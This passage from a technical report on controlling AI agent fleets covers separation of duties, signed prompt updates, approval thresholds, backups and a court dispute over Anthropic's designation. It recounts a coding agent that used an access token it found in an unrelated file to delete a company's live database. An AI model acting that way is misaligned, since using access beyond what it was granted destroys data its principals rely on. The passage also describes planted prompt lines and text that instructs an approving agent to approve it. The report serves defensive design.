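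The D.C. Circuit also considered changes made to a model before delivery. Before the hearing, it asked whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" they or their updates reached the department, according to the law firm Jones Walker. It ruled two to one that training a model to decline certain tasks counts as "manipulating" it. The court also considered it relevant that Anthropic could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

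The government's case is that commanders must know their systems will work, whatever the supplier's motives. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. The majority also pointed to tasks that Claude had refused to perform for government users. The California court discussed one such incident, in which a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem.

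Anthropic's supporters reply that the company stated its restrictions openly and offered to help the department move to another supplier. The California court found no articulable reason to believe Anthropic would sabotage its model, and noted that the department had kept negotiating with it after the ban. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that contractors must now accept the Secretary's terms or risk being called national security threats. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) points out that the ruling could cover any software company that can push updates or cut off customers who don't pay.

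The majority is right that an agent that declines an order because of its training can fail its owner at a bad moment, whatever the trainer's motives. But by that standard nearly every provider of AI models is a risk, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque model. The majority's reasoning is therefore more useful for deciding how much to depend on one supplier than for singling out Anthropic.

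The dispute also shows a problem with Forethought's proposals. A supplier that can make its agents refuse a government's orders can check that government, but this ability also gives power to the people who run the supplier. The government could not rewrite Anthropic's terms by itself, as Forethought correctly says, but it could exclude Anthropic and buy elsewhere. Hegseth told the company that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Having several suppliers makes it harder for one of them to control an army's agents, but it also lets a government choose the most compliant one.

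The California court granted Anthropic a permanent injunction, but the injunction doesn't affect the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld, according to *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (National Law Review, 2026). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remained in force while the request was pending.

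## Separation of duties over changes to agents

xAI had a review process for Grok's prompt, but in May 2025 somebody published a change without going through it. Separation of duties is meant to make that impossible. It divides a sensitive operation so that no one person or system can complete it alone. At the shop chain, the engineer who takes a drinks company's bribe could still write a line favouring its products, but the agents would not receive the line until somebody else had approved it.

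### Where the principle comes from

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, list separation of duties among eight design principles, calling it "separation of privilege". A lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one because different people or programs can keep the keys, so no single accident, deception or betrayal is enough to open the lock. Saltzer and Schroeder credit Roger Needham with applying this principle to computers in 1973. Banks already used it for safe-deposit boxes, and armed forces used it for launching nuclear weapons.

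In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson argued that commercial computer systems should enforce a similar rule from bookkeeping, in which different people order goods, record their arrival and authorise payment. One dishonest employee then can't easily pay for goods that never came. A clerk may prepare some payments and issue others, as long as they never issue a payment they prepared themselves. Two engineers at the shop chain could likewise approve each other's edits.

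Separation of duties is control AC-5 in the security control catalogue of NIST, the US standards agency. It requires an organisation to document the duties it will separate and then set access rights to match (Open Security Architecture, *AC-05 Separation of Duties*). NIST warns in its commentary that one person's rights in several systems can together violate separation of duties (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, *NIST 800-53 AC-5*). This could easily happen with changes to agents. For example, an engineer might need approval to edit the prompt in the agent store, but not to edit the file that sets which version the agents use.

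Least privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, means giving each person only the access their job requires. It would deny an accountant access to the prompt. But editing the prompt is the engineer's job, so least privilege alone would not stop the engineer from adding the drinks company's line.

Letting each of two administrators change the fleet alone provides redundancy, which is almost the opposite of separation of duties. The company can still make changes when one of them is ill, but an intruder can try both accounts and needs only one.

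In ordinary code review, a colleague reads a change to look for mistakes. This separates duties only if the system refuses changes that nobody else has approved and cancels an approval if the author later edits the text. Anthropic's service accepts changes made with any valid key for the customer's workspace, so a company could carefully review every prompt and still have no separation of duties.

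### Roles at the shop chain

The table shows one way to divide the work. Approvers sign off on a change with a cryptographic key, so approving changes and holding a signing key are one duty.

| Duty | Who has it | What the same person must never do | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a change | Buying managers and engineers | Approve that change | Nobody else would see a hidden line |
| Approve and sign | Three key holders, two for each change | Manage accounts | The holder could create a second approver and supply both signatures |
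| Release | Operations staff | Hold a signing key | Theft of one account could yield both a signature and the means to publish |
| Manage accounts | The identity team | Manage logs | The same person could grant access and erase the record of it |
| Delete backups | A storage administrator | Write or release changes | One person could send out a bad prompt and destroy the good ones |
| Read logs and investigate | Security staff | Write, approve or release changes | Staff would be investigating themselves |

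Many people can safely read logs that contain no passwords or keys. Being able to delete the logs or switch off logging is more dangerous, which is why NIST's commentary says that people who administer access must not also administer auditing.

A table like this can look sound and still leave a way to bypass the separation of duties. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of checking whether a user called O'Hara can reach a certain file. The check has to cover whether O'Hara has access now, and also whether O'Hara could change the list of people with access or change who may edit that list. At the chain, an engineer who cannot approve an edit might be able to add an account to the group of approvers. The two-person rule therefore has to cover changes to that group's membership and to the setting that turns the rule on.

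### The Update Framework

An intruder who controls the agent store could ignore these roles and serve unapproved text. The agents' software therefore needs its own way to check for approval, which digital signatures provide. The holder of a private key uses it to sign a file. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder signed the file and that nobody has altered it since.

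Signatures are much less useful if one key can sign everything. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) found that update systems of the time commonly worked this way, so one stolen key could be enough to put malicious software on users' computers. In August 2008 an intruder broke into the server that signed software for Fedora, a version of Linux. A passphrase protected the key, but staff typed the passphrase on that same server, where the intruder could have recorded it. Fedora then used the old key to sign the package containing its replacement, so users could not trust the new key if the intruder had the old one.

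At about the same time, someone broke into Red Hat, which makes another version of Linux, and obtained valid signatures on malicious copies of a program for remote logins. Red Hat believes the intruder never got the signing key, because it was kept inside special hardware. Samuel and colleagues treat the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to having the key. Locking the chain's key in a vault would do little good if someone with a stolen login could use the vault to sign files.

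Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework, an open system for software updates, to limit the harm from stolen keys. It divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys and minimum number of signatures. The table shows how it applies to the shop chain when the intruder also controls the agent store. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if the file changes.

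| Role | What its holders sign | Where the keys are | What an intruder gains by stealing enough of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys to trust for every role | Offline | Everything, by naming new keys for the other roles |
| Targets | The fingerprint and size of each approved prompt, tool list and permission record | Offline | Approval of a harmful prompt, which agents load once the snapshot and timestamp files also point to it |
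| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets file | Offline or online | Nothing alone. With the timestamp key, the power to combine a new prompt with an outdated supplier list |
| Timestamp | A dated statement identifying the newest snapshot | Online, with automatic signing | The power to hide new versions, but not to alter one |

The keys that need to be online are the easiest to steal, so The Update Framework gives them the least authority. When a shop's agent is due to start, the program that launches it goes through these steps:

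1. It starts from the root keys that the company built into it, and accepts a new root list only if enough of the existing root keys have signed it.
2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks its signature and expiry date. If nothing has changed since the last start, it can use the files it already has.
3. It downloads the snapshot file, compares its fingerprint with the one in the timestamp file, and checks that no version number has gone down. This prevents an intruder from bringing back an old prompt with a known weakness.
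4. It downloads the targets file and checks that at least two of the three key holders have signed it.
5. It downloads the prompt and gives it to the agent only if the fingerprint and size match.

On a hosted service, the provider loads the prompt, so the chain's launching program would have to check one stored version of the prompt and then pin the session to that version.

Hiding new versions can do harm. Suppose the company is sending out its fix for the fraudsters' trick that costs $200,000 a day. An intruder with the timestamp key could keep putting fresh dates on the old snapshot, so that the agents' software didn't detect the fix. This would work until the files that the intruder cannot sign expired. If those files last 30 days, the delay could cost about $6 million. A one-week lifetime would limit the loss to $1.4 million, but the key holders would have to sign new files every week.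 The company also has to decide what an agent does when its files expire, because The Update Framework detects the problem but leaves the response to the user.

If an intruder steals the targets keys, the root holders can sign a new list that leaves those keys out. Nobody can do this safely once an intruder has enough root keys. The specification then advises assuming that the attackers have taken over the machines, and replacing the root keys by another route. For the chain, that would mean reinstalling the launching program everywhere.

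The targets holders can also delegate part of their authority. A regional manager might sign the records of 1,000 shops but not the shared prompt. *Diplomat* (2016) applies delegation to public collections of software. An analysis of requests to PyPI, a large collection of Python programs, found that the design could protect over 99% of users even if an attacker controlled PyPI unnoticed for a month. However, PyPI holds many separate packages, while all 10,000 shops share one prompt, so delegating authority over other records would not protect any shop if the intruder could sign that prompt.

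Samuel and colleagues assume that whatever a project does before signing is secure. If two key holders sign "Choose the supplier with the lowest unit price", every check succeeds and every agent gets the bad instruction. The signatures also don't cover anything outside the signed files, such as an agent's memory or a web page it reads.

### How many signatures to require

Under threshold approval, an action needs the consent of at least k out of n key holders. A higher threshold makes theft harder and absence more troublesome. Suppose an intruder has a 2% chance of gaining control of any one holder's key while it is in use, and each holder has a 10% chance of being absent when the company needs a signature. If these events are independent and p is the probability for one holder, the probability that it happens to at least two of three is

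3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term covers the three possible pairs, and the second covers all three holders together. With p at 2%, the result is about 0.12%. The same formula gives the chance that absences block a change under a two-of-three rule, since two absences leave only one person to sign. If each holder has a 10% chance of being absent, the chance of a blocked change is 2.8%.

| Signatures needed | Intruder controls enough keys | Too few holders present | Intruder succeeds if holders share a login system |
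|---|---|---|---|
| One of two | 4.0% | 1% | 4.4% |
| One of one | 2% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 2.8% | 0.62% |
| Three of three | 0.0008% | 27% | 0.50% |
| Three of five | 0.008% | 0.9% | 0.51% |

If the company makes one shared change a day, a two-of-three rule would delay a change on about ten days a year, compared with 37 with a single holder and 99 if all three must sign. Two of three is better than a single holder on both counts. Three of five is better still, but the company would have to find and train two more people.

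The last column adds a login system that all the holders use to unlock their keys. If an intruder has a 0.5% chance of taking over that system, and can then sign as any holder, a takeover is about four times as likely as the theft of two separate keys. Raising the threshold from two keys to three lowers the total risk only from 0.62% to 0.50%. Keeping the keys on separate devices that the login system cannot unlock would lower it to 0.12%, even with a threshold of two. An early guide to The Update Framework, published by Nmap, similarly advises that no single point of failure should give access to the keys of both the targets role and the release role.

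These figures also depend on how long the holders keep their keys. An intruder can steal one key years after another and use both if they are still valid. If the risk for each key is 2% a year and nobody replaces a key for five years, that risk rises to about 9.6% over the whole period. The chance that an intruder collects two of the three keys rises to about 2.6%, 22 times the figure for one year.

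### Requiring a second administrator

Within days of the attack on Stryker, Microsoft's *Best practices for securing Microsoft Intune* (2026) recommended a feature called Multi Admin Approval. According to Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval*, Intune holds back a protected change until a different account, in a group of approvers, accepts it. The rule covers requests from other programs as well as clicks in the console; otherwise, an intruder could avoid it by writing a short script.

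CISA's alert of 18 March recommends a second approval for changes to scripts, applications, access roles and configurations, as well as for device wipes. Configurations matter most for agents because they include prompts, tool lists and spending limits.

CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* (2025) had already described the feature a year before the attack. US bank regulators also expected banks to require approval from more than one privileged user for certain administrative changes, according to American Banker's *Iran-linked cyberattack prompts Microsoft Intune warnings*. The recommendation to require a second approval is well reasoned, but neither Microsoft nor CISA cites any measurement of how often a second approval stops an attack.

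At Stryker, the rule would have put a second obstacle in front of intruders who had stolen a single account. But if they could also have added the account they reportedly created to the group of approvers, they could have given both approvals themselves. Requiring approval from two accounts therefore doesn't ensure that two people agree. Microsoft recommends requiring approval first for device wipes and changes to administrators' roles, which would close part of this gap.

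### Whether a second person notices errors

The threshold figures assume that an honest key holder never signs a harmful change. Hospitals offer a useful test of this assumption, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it.

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies of double-checking medication in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*. Only three were of good quality. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no significant effect, and the third measured only whether nurses double-checked as required. They concluded that there is too little evidence to say that two checks are better than one.

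This does not show that the second check is useless. In the good study that found no significant effect, 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient. Nurses who had to double-check caught a planted dose error 33% of the time, against 9% for those who did not, but the sample was too small to rule out chance, and the two groups were giving different drugs. *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, a reply from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, accepts that good studies are lacking but defends selective use of the checks.

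How the second nurse checks seems to matter a great deal. In a "primed" check, the second nurse already knows what the first one found. According to IVTEAM, an observational study of children in hospital found that primed checks were very common and reduced errors no more than a single check did. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites data in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required checks, but only about 1% were fully independent.

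In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors could still be corrected when the nurses double-checked, but all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of them, the nurses discussed the faulty step without noticing the fault. Time pressure may explain some of this, but familiarity can have a similar effect on a quiet ward. A nurse in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that had been right on Wednesday and had not changed.

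An approver at the shop chain has more time than a nurse in an emergency, but the judgement is harder because no document gives the correct wording of a prompt in the way a prescription gives the correct dose. Approvers probably don't do much better than nurses.

If key holders approve requests routinely, requiring signatures from two of three holders can be less safe than relying on one. The chance that an intruder controls exactly one of the three is about 5.8%, and that intruder can ask the other two for the second signature. If the request succeeds half the time, the intruder's overall chance is about 3%, compared with 2% when the company has only one holder. The two-of-three rule is safer only if the intruder gets the second signature less than about a third of the time.

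*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse work from the original order, and the chain can make its own checks more independent in the same way. An approver would start with the manager's request to cut costs, write down which orders ought to change, and run the new prompt on test data before reading the author's explanation. An approver who did this for the unit-price line might notice that it no longer mentioned late deliveries.

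The company can also measure how often approvers sign carelessly by planting harmful changes that the release program will block even if they are approved. If the approvers reject eight in a row, the company can be 95% confident that they would sign fewer than about a third of such changes. The approvers must not be able to recognise the planted changes, and the changes should resemble what a real intruder would write, or the test will underestimate how often approvers would sign a harmful change.

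### Collusion and emergencies

According to NIST's commentary, separation of duties reduces the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", which doesn't cover two people who cooperate. But a bribed engineer would have to find a willing approver, and any colleague they ask might report the attempt.

Approval is a weaker check if the engineer can choose the approver. Suppose the chain trains ten approvers, and one of them, a friend of the engineer, will sign anything. If the engineer chooses, the edit goes through. If the release program chooses at random, the friend gets the request only 10% of the time. The engineer could still withdraw the edit and resubmit it until the program chose the friend, so the program should send a resubmitted edit back to the same approver. Random choice doesn't protect against a chief executive who can dismiss all ten approvers. At least one approver would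 then need an employer or a manager whom the chief executive doesn't control.

Emergency changes are another way around the rule. Microsoft advises companies to document an emergency path and review every change made through it afterwards. A later review may be enough for an honest mistake, but an intruder could have spent $80 million by the next day. The emergency path should therefore let one person reduce what agents can do, but never increase it.

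At the chain, any one key holder could pause ordering for up to six hours, which would delay about $2.5 million of orders. A second holder would have to agree before anyone extended or repeated the pause. With three holders, an intruder has a 5.9% chance of gaining the power to pause ordering, compared with 0.12% for the power to rewrite the prompt. However, the intruder can do far less with a pause. One holder might also be allowed to restore a recent prompt that two people had already approved, as long as the company removes versions with known weaknesses from the list of approved prompts.

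New text should need two signatures, even when it is urgent. The company loses about $8,000 for each hour that the fix for the fraudsters' trick is delayed, so phoning a second signer at night is cheaper than letting one account rewrite 10,000 agents. The company would need a rota so that somebody always answers.

### Agents that approve changes

A company that lets agents improve one another's prompts will be tempted to let agents approve the changes too. An approving agent in the same fleet as the writing agent doesn't provide separation of duties, because whoever controls the agent store can rewrite both. An intruder with that control would change the approver's prompt first and then submit a harmful edit.

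Having one agent approve another's changes is a weak safeguard even without an intruder. Two agents that run on the same model may overlook the same fault. The approving agent also has to read the proposed text, which might contain an instruction to approve it.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes a stricter division of duties for agents' actions. One layer of software proposes an action, another decides whether to allow it, a third issues the permission, and a checkpoint verifies the permission before the action is carried out. Goujon describes this as a separation of powers, but the deciding layer can by itself widen what the agents may do. Changes to that layer would therefore need their own human signatures. The book is a design proposal and reports no empirical results.

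An agent can still be useful as an extra reviewer that can block a change but cannot supply either of the two signatures. Unlike a person, it doesn't become less attentive after reading many edits. The chain would need to keep the reviewer's prompt and credentials outside the agent store it inspects, under different administrators. Preferably, the reviewer would also run on another provider's model.

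Human approvers cannot read every edit that agents might propose. If each of the 10,000 shop agents suggested one edit a week to its own record, the approvers would receive about 1,430 a day, and reading them at one minute each would take nearly 24 hours. Software could accept edits to a shop's delivery days or stock levels within limits that two people have signed. The approvers could then focus on edits to the shared prompt, the tool lists, the spending limits and the supplier accounts, where one bad edit can do the most damage.

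## Distributed backups of agents

Two careful approvers can still sign a bad prompt, and an intruder who takes over the agent store can delete every good prompt. The shop chain would then have to rebuild its agents from copies kept elsewhere. The success of the recovery would depend mostly on decisions the chain had made long before, such as who could delete those copies.

### Replicas, backups and archives

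A replica is a live copy that receives every change. Suppose the chain runs a second agent store in another city, ready to take over if the first breaks. When the manager saves the line about the lowest unit price, the other store receives it about a second later. *Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, calls replication a flawed answer to the question "Do you have a backup?" because the system also sends a corrupt record or a mistaken deletion to every replica, probably before anyone can isolate the problem.

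A backup is a copy of an earlier state that later changes cannot alter. An archive also keeps old records, but for auditors and courts. Google calls a copy a backup only if staff can load it back into the application, and accepts that fetching old payment logs from an archive for an audit might take a week. The chain can archive its old order records, but it could not wait a week to recover its prompt, because the shops keep only three days' stock.

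The agent store's version history is harder to classify. Software that automatically restores the last good version relies on this history, which works well against honest mistakes. But the history is kept in the same store as the agents, under the same administrators, so an intruder who controls the store may be able to destroy the history.

In its guidance on controllers for agents, AWS recommends redundant equipment, durable records of unfinished work and regular recovery drills, but does not list backups. A company that followed only this guidance could recover quickly from a broken machine but have no clean copy of an agent's prompt to restore after a bad change.

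### What to save

| Part | What to save | What can go wrong when staff restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The harness and the exact versions of the software it uses | On a hosted service, the provider may have retired that version |
| Prompts | The shared prompt, each shop's record and the approvals for every version | An old version may already contain an intruder's line |
| Tool definitions | The tool list and the descriptions that the model reads | A supplier may have changed its order form since |
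| Permissions | Spending limits and approved suppliers | A supplier that the company dropped for dishonesty comes back |
| Credentials | Only a list of the accounts, without the keys | Saved keys may be the ones the intruder copied |
| Memory | Each shop's notes, with dates | The notes may be false or out of date |
| Logs | Every order and every change to the store | Staff need them to find the clean version, so an intruder has a reason to delete them |
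| Model | The exact version name, or the model itself if the company runs it | The provider may have withdrawn it |

Storage is cheap enough to keep many copies. If each shop's record and memory take up one megabyte, the whole fleet's data fits in about 10 gigabytes, less than many phones hold.

The model is the one part that a customer of a hosted service can't back up, because the customer has only its name. In June 2026, a company whose agents ran on Fable 5 could have had perfect backups of everything else and still been unable to start any of them for 19 days, because only Anthropic could restore the model. The chain can prepare by saving a few hundred past cases, each with the stock figures and the order that the old model placed, and using them to test a replacement. It could instead choose a model whose developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training.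 The chain could then store the weights, often hundreds of gigabytes, and restore exactly the same model, but it would need machines that can run it.

### Copies that one event can destroy

A useful backup consists of several copies in different places. Each copy has its own administrators and credentials, nobody can alter it, and staff have rehearsed restoring it. Four incidents show what happens when a company or government meets only some of these conditions.

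UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, kept duplicate systems in two places, both hosted by Google. It lost both at once in May 2024, according to a joint statement by the fund and Google (UniSuper, 2024). Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the loss to early 2023, when Google's staff left one field blank while setting up a private cloud for the fund. The system therefore set a one-year term and deleted the private cloud when the year ended. Google warns customers before deletions they request, but UniSuper had not requested this one and got no warning. Its online services were unavailable for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*.

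According to the joint statement, backups with another provider limited the loss. Google's later review adds that backups in its own storage service, in the same region as the deleted systems, also survived and were instrumental in the recovery. Deleting the private cloud did not delete either set of backups, but it did delete the duplicate in the second location, which was part of that cloud. Distance therefore mattered less than whether a copy belonged to the private cloud.

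The distance between backups matters more in a fire. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire while a worker was moving it in a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon. The fire burned out one computer room and stopped all 709 systems in the building, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report by the country's National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회).

Of the 96 systems in the room, 95 had backups, according to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*. The exception was G-Drive, where 125,000 officials kept their working files. An interior ministry official described G-Drive as large, slow storage with no backup, according to Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*. The ministry judged all 858 terabytes unrecoverable, though it believed that final reports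 survived in a separate document system. A copy of G-Drive in another city would have preserved the other files.

### Copies that one login can delete

Code Spaces, a company that stored program code for its customers, closed after an intruder got into the control panel of its Amazon cloud account in June 2014. *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (Dissent, 2014) preserves the company's closing notice. The intruder demanded money. When the company changed its passwords to try to take back the panel, the intruder used spare logins created in advance and began deleting the company's data. The attack lasted 12 hours and removed every snapshot of the company's disks and every storage bucket.

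The notice lists "offsite backups" among the losses. It doesn't give their location, but the intruder could evidently reach them from the panel. The intruder did this damage without ever obtaining the keys to the company's machines. Some customers' code survived on live machines after all its backups were gone.

An AI agent did something similar by mistake in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test system when it had a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume contained the live database. Railway's manual said that wiping a volume also deleted its backups,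 and the newest copy PocketOS could still restore was three months old.

Crane was writing roughly 30 hours after the deletion, before the outcome was clear. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered all the data. The backups had survived the agent's deletion of the database and only looked unavailable. Railway also keeps copies at another site in case it loses a data centre. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported the recovery.

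PocketOS could not have counted on this, because a company can't plan around a copy that it cannot see, request or test. A customer who lost a database on 13 April had asked Railway for any earlier copy, and a Railway employee replied that deletion by this route was immediate and permanent (*Postgress volume lost* (2026)).

At both Code Spaces and PocketOS, one credential controlled both the live data and the backups that the customer knew about. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends that a backup service refuse destructive requests from any of the customer's accounts, including administrator accounts. The customer and the service agree in advance on a separate channel for exceptions, such as a phone call with a passphrase that the customer keeps on paper. The customer can also use this channel if an intruder deletes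 its accounts instead of its data.

A weaker protection is soft deletion, in which the service hides the data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period. Railway already gave dashboard users 48 hours to undo a deletion, and it later extended this to requests from programs (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). That would have been enough for PocketOS, which noticed its loss immediately, but not for a backup that nobody checks for months. The NCSC therefore wants alerts that reach the owner even when an intruder controls the owner's systems.

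An intruder can also destroy good backups without deleting them directly. If the service keeps only the latest 30 backups, the intruder can save 30 bad ones in a few minutes and replace all the good ones. The NCSC therefore advises keeping backups for a fixed time rather than keeping a fixed number, for example daily backups for a month and monthly backups for a year.

### Copies that nobody has practised loading

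Most of the destroyed Korean systems had backups, but recovery was slow. Six days after the fire, staff had restored 110 of the 647 systems that the government was then counting. Full recovery took 95 days. None of the 96 destroyed systems had a standby server elsewhere, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). An employee of the data centre told the committee's investigators that restoring backups by hand and bringing in new equipment had taken much of the time.

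The Korean government now requires organisations with a disaster recovery system to hold a realistic drill at least once a year. The committee's model for these drills is the state nuclear power company, which cuts the power to its own headquarters without warning. Google similarly has its teams demonstrate recovery rather than practise making backups. Each team sets a target for how quickly its data must be available again after various failures, then shows that it can meet the target.

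The chain could rehearse a recovery by restoring 100 agents, without the power to send orders, into an empty account with another provider. The first attempt would probably reveal something missing from the backup, such as a tool description stored only on an engineer's laptop.

### Bringing back 10,000 agents

Suppose an intruder adds a line to the shared prompt that makes the agents prefer an accomplice's goods. Head office discovers it 45 days later, after it has cost the chain $200,000 a day, or $9 million in total. The chain keeps daily backups for a month and monthly backups for a year.

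1. **Stop the agents.** Staff first make sure that the intruder cannot reach the backups, and list every login to the controller. They then revoke all the logins together and pause all new sessions. Code Spaces changed its passwords while the intruder still had spare logins, and lost its data.
2. **Find the last clean version.** All 30 daily copies contain the line, so staff turn to the monthly ones. If the line is in every copy since the break-in, they can check the middle copy, discard half of the list and repeat. Six checks are enough for 42 copies.
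3. **Replace the credentials.** The 10,000 shops have 50,000 supplier keys. A program that replaces one key a second needs about 14 hours. Starting with each shop's milk and bread supplier would make the most urgent 10,000 keys ready in under three.
4. **Restore a few.** Staff load the clean version for 300 randomly chosen shops.
5. **Compare their behaviour.** Staff check the new orders against those from before the break-in.
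6. **Widen.** The clean version goes to 3,000 shops and then to all 10,000.

If the search takes 12 hours, replacing the keys takes 14 hours, and staff watch each test group for six hours, the clean version goes to all 10,000 shops after 38 hours, at 2 a.m. on Wednesday. The pause delays about $15 million of orders. Shops run short of bread and milk, but most shelves stay full.

The intruder's line raised the average order only from $250 to $255, which makes it hard to detect by comparing behaviour. If orders typically vary by about $100 around the average, the chain needs about 6,300 orders from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 300 test shops would take more than five days to place that many. Staff can test the restored agents faster by giving them stock figures from before the break-in, blocking them from sending anything, and comparing each proposed order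 with the one in the logs. The differences between shops then cancel out. If two orders for the same stock vary by about $20 by chance, roughly 125 pairs are enough, and staff can run them before the first real order. This test would still miss a line that takes effect only in December.

In this example, the last clean copy could be up to 75 days old, since the chain has only monthly copies from that period. Staff would have to add back the genuine changes made since then, using the signed approvals to tell them apart from the intruder's. A chain that kept only the 30 daily copies would have no clean version. Proof that nobody has altered a copy since staff made it wouldn't help if the intruder had already changed the prompt by then.

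Long delays like this one are not unusual. The intruder in the Drift case had access to Salesloft's code from March but stole customers' data in August. Accidental damage can also go unnoticed. In Google's study of 19 of its own data recoveries, the hardest involved low-level damage that staff discovered weeks or months after releasing the faulty software. A company should therefore keep some copies for longer than it might take to notice a break-in, which probably means a year or more.

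### What a restore cannot undo

After PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, its newest customers were missing from the database. Stripe, the payment company, was still billing them. Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Restoring a clean prompt also doesn't cancel the shop chain's orders for the accomplice's goods. Head office has to cancel the orders it can, return any goods suppliers will take back, and go to court over the rest.

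Restoring an agent's memory can cause duplicate orders. Suppose each agent keeps a note of the goods on their way to its shop, and deliveries take a day. At any moment, the fleet is waiting for about $10 million of goods. If the agents stop and staff load month-old notes before those goods arrive, the notes won't list them, and the agents may order them again. Suppliers that check for repeated order numbers won't catch this, because the agents will give the new orders new numbers. Staff should get a list of open orders from the suppliers before restarting the agents.

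It may be better not to restore some memory at all, because losing useful notes seems a smaller risk than keeping notes planted by an intruder. Nobody can read the notes of 10,000 agents to find the false ones, and the date of the last clean copy may differ from shop to shop. An agent with blank notes has to relearn which suppliers deliver late, but it could get most of that from the company's delivery records.

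### Protecting copies from both loss and theft

Each extra full copy of an agent makes it less likely that every copy will be lost, but more likely that the agent will be stolen, because a thief needs only one copy. Suppose that in a given year each storage site has a 1% chance of leaking its copy and a 5% chance of losing it, independently of the other sites. With five sites, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. The chance of losing all five copies is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million.

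Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, gives up some of that safety against loss for much more safety against theft. It divides a secret into n shares so that any k of them are enough to rebuild it, while k − 1 reveal nothing. If the chain needs three shares out of five, a thief has to rob at least three sites. The chance of that is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵

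or about 0.001%. The terms cover leaks at exactly three, four and five sites. The chain cannot rebuild the secret if it loses three or more shares, and the same formula with 5% in place of 1% gives about 0.12%.

| Method | Chance that a thief gets the secret | Chance that the owner loses it |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 1% | 5% |
| Two full copies | 2% | 0.25% |
| Five full copies | 4.9% | 0.00003% |
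| Any two of five shares | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| Any three of five shares | 0.001% | 0.12% |
| All five shares | Practically zero | 23% |

The best method depends on how bad a loss would be compared with a theft. On these figures, requiring three of five shares is better than keeping five full copies unless a loss would be more than about 42 times as bad as a theft. Requiring two shares is a reasonable compromise. It makes theft about 50 times less likely than keeping five full copies does, and loss much less likely than requiring three shares does.

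Small numbers show how the method works. Let the secret be 7, and let any two shares be enough to recover it. The owner picks a random number, here 5, and uses it as the slope of a line:

y = 7 + 5x (modulo 13)

"Modulo 13" means keeping only the remainder after division by 13. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0, and each site gets the height at another point.

| Site (x) | 7 + 5x | Share (remainder) |
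|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 17 | 4 |
| 3 | 22 | 9 |
| 4 | 27 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 |

Two points determine a line, so the shares from sites 1 and 2 are enough to recover the secret. The slope is 4 − 12 = −8, which is 5 modulo 13. The secret is the line's value one step before site 1, which is 12 − 5 = 7.

A thief with only site 2's share learns nothing about the secret, because each secret from 0 to 12 matches that share with exactly one slope. For example, a secret of 0 matches with a slope of 2, and a secret of 1 with a slope of 8. This works only because the shares are remainders. In ordinary arithmetic, site 2's share would be 17, and the thief could work out that the secret was odd, because it would be 17 minus twice a whole number.

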